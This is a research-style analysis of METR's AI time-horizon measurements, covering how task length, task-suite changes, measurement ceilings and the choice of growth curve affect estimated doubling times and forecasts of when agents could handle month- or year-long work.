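### Lengthening tasks for agents

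More realistic designs control length less strictly. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built longer tasks for agents in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. In the operating-system and database tasks, they added steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, such as another permission check or filter. For websites and the robot, they joined separate tasks into one.

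GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both did worse as tasks got longer, and their success rates fell suddenly after a certain number of additions to the task. The drop came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor planning and to agents losing track of earlier instructions. For example, an agent sets a filter for new products and, many pages later, puts a refurbished one in the basket.

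This is some evidence that length causes failure outside arithmetic, and that its effect depends on the kind of work. But each longer set of tasks kept the shorter tasks and added new ones, so the comparison isn't strictly between the same task at two lengths. METR would also mostly count joined tasks as several short tasks.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) provides a less controlled comparison, between shorter and longer tasks within families of similar tasks. It used 120 tasks from six families and measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Counting the model's own actions could make failed tasks look longer, since a failing model may repeat itself until it reaches the limit. Averaged over eight models, the success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest, with a 95% interval from 29 to 58. Differences between families can't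 explain this fall, but tasks in the same family could also differ in ways other than length, and *InteractiveWorld* states that the result doesn't prove that length causes failure.

The available designs therefore trade control against realism. The arithmetic experiments show that added length can cause failure, but they can't establish how large the effect is in software engineering. Comparisons of realistic tasks come closer to the work that matters, but other task properties vary with length.

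### More time for the same task

Another kind of experiment keeps the task fixed and changes how long the agent may work on it. The best-known example, RE-Bench, compared AI agents with human experts on the same machine learning problems in 2024. The experts gained much more from extra time than the agents did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 State of AI in 10 Charts* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours.

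The agents of 2026 benefit from much longer periods of work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Cole and colleagues ran six models with between 1/128 of the time limit and all of it, and every model scored higher with more time. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 at short limits, but Fable had the highest score at the full limit. Cole and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so they don't show whether human experts would still overtake them.

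Extra time can have a large effect. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), the model kimi-k3 scored 0.184 on 24 tasks when given 45 minutes per task and 0.541 when given 180 minutes. Its score rose most on the test where it had done worst at the shorter limit.

These experiments change the time available, not the amount of work required, so they don't measure the effect of task length. A rising score shows that an agent can use extra time to make progress on a given problem, but not how it would do on a problem that required twice as much work. The RE-Bench result therefore isn't direct evidence that long tasks were harder for AI because of their length.

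Agents may also fall short on long tasks because they stop too soon. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent stopped on its own, typically after about a third of the time available. Comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline.

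Scores seem to level off with time partly because fewer agents are still working. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the late flattening to runs that had ended. Restarting agents when they quit would have added 4.4 points within the same time limit. Some failures on long tasks may therefore come from poor decisions about when to stop, which a different scaffold could partly correct without improving the model.

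## What changing the task set does to trends and forecasts

METR has replaced its task suite twice since March 2025, and both times the published doubling time got shorter. Many readers took this as a sign that AI progress had sped up, but the new tasks could also explain the change. Although neither replacement was made to test the trend, each serves as a natural experiment on it.

### The trend on each set of tasks

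| Task set | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Original suite without the SWAA questions | 2023 to early 2025 | 5.7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mostly 2024 | 2.3 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | 2023 to late 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Suite of November 2026 | Up to late 2026 | 3.6 months |

SWE-bench Verified has a much shorter doubling time than the other task sets. Kwa and colleagues traced this to the recorded human times, which were far too short for the easy bugs.

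METR replaced the original suite because it was becoming too easy for models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed some flawed tasks and added longer ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

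The November 20, 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added even longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results, which are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The table can't show how much of the change comes from the tasks, because each change of suite also added newer models. Separating the two effects requires testing either newer models on the old tasks or the same models on both suites.

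### Newer models on the old tasks

The speed-up was visible before METR changed any tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's suite at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 figure, about 4.4 months, is almost the same as the later result from Time Horizon 1.1, but it is imprecise because it covers less than a year and only a few models.

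Results from the rest of 2025 are consistent with this. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, or one doubling every 3.5 months. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 49 minutes that November. That is 2.3 doublings in nine months, a similar rate of one every 3.9 months.

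So the new tasks can't be the main reason for the faster growth in 2025. But this comparison doesn't rule out other confounding, such as developers increasingly training their models on the subjects in METR's suite.

### The same models on both suites

A new suite changes the measured growth rate only if it moves some models' horizons more than others. Measured in doublings,

growth on new suite = growth on old suite + (later model's shift − earlier model's shift).

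Claude Opus 4.5's horizon barely changed between the two suites, from 289 minutes on the original to 293 minutes in Lewis's later figure. Between these measurements, METR corrected its regularization mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Without it, the new tasks might have raised this model's horizon by as much as a quarter, or about a third of a doubling.

Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. The original long-run trend, extended back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 207 days per doubling, implies 5.4 minutes at GPT-4's release in March 2023. From these starting points, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.2 times on the new one in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That is one doubling every 5.6 months on the old suite and every 5.2 months on the new one.

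This estimate is rough because it relies on two models, one of the four figures comes from a trend line, and Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves differently from METR. A line through all the models could show a larger effect. But both sets of evidence suggest that the new tasks made growth look somewhat faster and that newer models account for more of the change.

The doubling time of 3.6 months on the November suite is also close to the earlier results for recent models on Time Horizon 1.1, where the horizon doubled about every four months among models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months among those from 2025 alone. Adding much longer tasks therefore didn't make the growth rate jump again. If the faster growth had come only from a few odd tasks among the longest in Time Horizon 1.1, it should have slowed once METR added more long tasks.

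Joining individual points from different suites is less reliable, because the result can depend on a single uncertain measurement near the top of the old suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 in February 2026, and the best models reached about 40 hours on the new suite in November. That is 1.7 doublings in nine months, or one every 5.2 months, which looks like a slowdown. But Barry's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, after correcting for noise in human times, is 7 hours 38 minutes. Starting from that figure gives one doubling every 3.8 months, and the apparent slowdown disappears.

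### Timing very long tasks

The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, one attempt at a 167-hour task would cost $8,350 to $16,700 before bonuses, and METR would need several attempts because many fail.

Errors in these estimates have a large effect on measured recent growth, because the horizon has doubled only a few times since the last suite. Suppose METR records the horizon as rising from 10 hours to 40, which is two doublings. If the 40-hour tasks really take 20 hours and the 10-hour estimate is correct, the horizon would have doubled only once, and growth would be half as fast as it looked.

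The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler offers little reassurance here because it mainly tested random errors and errors that affect every task by the same factor. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the wider difficulty in the title of their update, which describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### The measurement ceiling

A suite can measure a model's horizon only if it contains tasks that the model fails. METR reached this limit with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. An early estimate put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, 2026, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

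Five tasks provide little information. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of them, the share it solves has a standard error of 22 percentage points. If its success curve has a slope like GPT-5's, that corresponds to an error in its time horizon of about 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three in either direction. METR's fit also uses the model's results on shorter tasks, which narrows the error. But those results help determine a 16-hour horizon only if the success curve keeps the same shape up to that length.

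The uncertainty is larger on the upper side. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 hours (the estimate divided by 2.3) to about 66 hours (5.5 times the estimate). When one of METR's resamples leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to lower the fitted curve, and the estimated horizon becomes very long.

Cotra reports that the suite behind that estimate had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably. The model could therefore do many day-long tasks some of the time, but the five tasks it never solved are too few to locate its time horizon precisely.

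Leaving out the models above the ceiling creates a different problem, because it removes models according to the quantity whose growth is being measured. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the software business, does this when it extends METR's trend to tasks of up to 2,000 hours. It follows METR's rule of omitting any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours.

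For example, three models released at the same time might each have a true horizon of 16 hours but, because of measurement error, have measured horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours. The rule removes the third model, and the geometric mean of the other two is 11.3 hours, half a doubling too low. Since this happens only to the newest models, the trend line flattens at its upper end and growth looks too slow. Keeping the unreliable measurements risks making growth look too fast, because noise in human times tends to make the top horizons too long.

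The chart also leaves out some models for other reasons. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a measurement, and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### From a week to a year

The difference between the doubling times matters a great deal for forecasts. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings above a week. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the three published doubling times give these dates:

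| Doubling time | One-month tasks (167 hours) | One-year tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months away, early 2028 | 40 months away, early 2030 |
| 4.3 months | 9 months away, August 2027 | 24 months away, late 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 7 months away, mid-2027 | 20 months away, mid-2028 |

An error in the starting point moves these dates less. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours, every date moves back by one doubling time (3.6 to 7 months).

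The uncertainty ranges for such projections are often too narrow. *The Customer Is the Builder* resampled the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, and states that the range reflects only variation between models, not uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks.

Forecasts for other kinds of work also depend on the slope of the success curve for that work. Suppose the slope on METR's suite is GPT-5's 0.565 per doubling of task length, and models gain equally in log-odds on the other work. If the slope for the other work is 0.8, the horizon doubles every 5.1 months instead of every 3.6, and one-year tasks are 29 months away. If the slope is 0.4, the horizon doubles every 2.5 months, and one-year tasks are 14 months away.

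Confounding can therefore make a forecast too early or too late. METR's longer tasks are messier, which slows measured growth, but very long tasks also have to be specified precisely, which speeds it up. Nobody has measured both effects on the November suite, so it isn't clear which is larger.

### How forecasts have fared

Extending the long-run trend in a straight line gave a one-month horizon in 2030, and in January 2026 Kwa still thought the original paper had done well on this point.

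By November 2026 the forecast looked too late. Doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives a horizon of about eight hours for that month, a fifth of the reported horizon of one working week. For one-month tasks to arrive only at the start of 2030, the horizon would now have to double about every 18 months. If growth instead returned to one doubling every seven months, that date would hold only if the new suite overstates today's horizon about tenfold.

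Cotra's forecast came into doubt sooner. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a median 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median higher because it was unclear whether the recent, faster trend would continue.

In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, more than double that of a model released ten weeks earlier. On March 5 Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that by the end of the year models would exceed 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite.

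The reported working week is well above the January median, but equal to the 80th percentile of about 40 hours and less than half the revised figure. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured it on different tasks, and newer models may do better. Still, the revision relied partly on a measurement close to the ceiling. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and also cited the browser and compiler projects, but those had unusually precise specifications.

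The faster trend gave a more accurate forecast. In September 2025, Rein tentatively favored a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a forecast starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon reaches 36 hours by November 2026, close to the reported 40 hours, even though METR had changed the task suite twice in the meantime.

### The shape of the curve

All these forecasts assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR tested this assumption on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected an S-curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. METR notes that fitting an S-curve using only data from its early part is unreliable, since small differences in the data lead to very different upper limits.

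Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches a less confident conclusion because several growth curves fitted METR's newer data about equally well but gave different forecasts.

For example, suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. Each later doubling could be as long as the one before it, 10% longer, or 10% shorter. The same rule applies to the doublings before November 2026.

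| Each doubling takes | Horizon a year earlier | 2,000 hours | 40,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 3.0 hours | In 29 months | In 63 months |
| As long as the last | 5.0 hours | In 23 months | In 40 months |
| 10% less than the last | 7.1 hours | In 18 months | In 26 months |

A year earlier, the model with the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The wide 95% confidence interval for that estimate includes all three values in the second column. Yet the dates when the three curves reach 20 years of work differ by about three years. On the last curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into that period.

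Measurements from earlier years would better distinguish these particular curves. But the pace also increased around 2024, which could have been a single change or part of a steady acceleration. These two explanations fit similar data but lead to very different forecasts.

The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

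Some forecasters expect AI time horizons to double faster and faster. Kwa finds one argument for this persuasive. An AI that could do everything people can would be able to finish tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. AI may also speed up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

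There is also reason to expect a slowdown, because developers rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 and can't keep increasing it as fast once it makes up a large share of their computing budget. On this view, the doubling time should return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months doesn't show a slowdown yet, but a trend fitted to several years of models would be slow to reveal a recent change.

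### Differences in difficulty and the 80% horizon

Moss also found that 80% horizons change by about a factor of ten when the analysis allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. This matters for forecasts of when AI will do work reliably, because the 80% horizon depends on how often a model fails at tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and its log-odds of success on tasks of typical difficulty fall by 1 each time task length doubles. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, its 80% horizon would be 3.1 hours. If instead half the tasks at every length were as hard as typical tasks 16 times as long, and the other half were as easy as typical tasks one-sixteenth as long, the 80% horizon would be only 23 minutes. The 50% horizon would still be eight hours, because the two halves balance. At 23 minutes, the model would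 solve nearly all of the easy half but only 60% of the hard half, which would be as difficult as typical six-hour tasks.

An 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty can therefore be many times longer than one for a task drawn at random. Someone deciding whether to hand over a batch of unsorted tasks needs the second figure. If difficulty varies equally at every task length, both horizons grow at the same rate, but with a tenfold gap, the second reaches any milestone 12 months later if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 23 months later if they double every seven.

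### What a year-long horizon would mean

A further problem with forecasts for one-year tasks is that few tasks of that length exist in the form METR measures. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. METR's suite can't be used to tell which, because it has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges.

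Cotra doubts that many software projects are single tasks that take a year. An hour-long task, such as fixing one failing test, is almost impossible to divide between people. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labor nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If this holds without exception, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Beyond that point, the horizon would rise very quickly even if the models improved little.

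Cotra thinks dividing a large project into smaller tasks probably won't fully work. Workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. A METR colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that work the team can do in parallel wouldn't count as extra length. Using that measure would change the trend and its forecasts again.

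### Predicting with a confounded trend

A confounded trend can still predict well if its cause continues and the new tasks resemble the old ones. If horizons grow because developers keep training on checkable programming problems, the trend will predict results on next year's checkable programming problems. The four-month trend kept predicting results through two changes of task suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* proposes a similar check, which fits the trend only to models released before coding agents took off and compares it with later models. As the paper notes, this check shows how well the earlier trend tracked later benchmark results, but it can't validate the trend's future path.

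The prediction becomes less reliable as the work changes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* warns that its horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. Companies' internal work differs from METR's suite in at least the human baseline and the kind of task. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

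Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's trend fail for real research work. He derives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's scale on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. METR's 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. If the best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November, their 80% horizon was more likely 7 to 10 hours than 26.7. That would reduce the gap with OpenAI's internal work to a factor of 33 to 50, which is still at least five doublings, or 18 to 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

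That estimate assumes both horizons grow at the same rate. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and the tasks employees assign may have become harder as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. If the difference in growth persists, the delay will lengthen, and even an accurate forecast of METR's chart will be of little use for predicting when AI can do this work.
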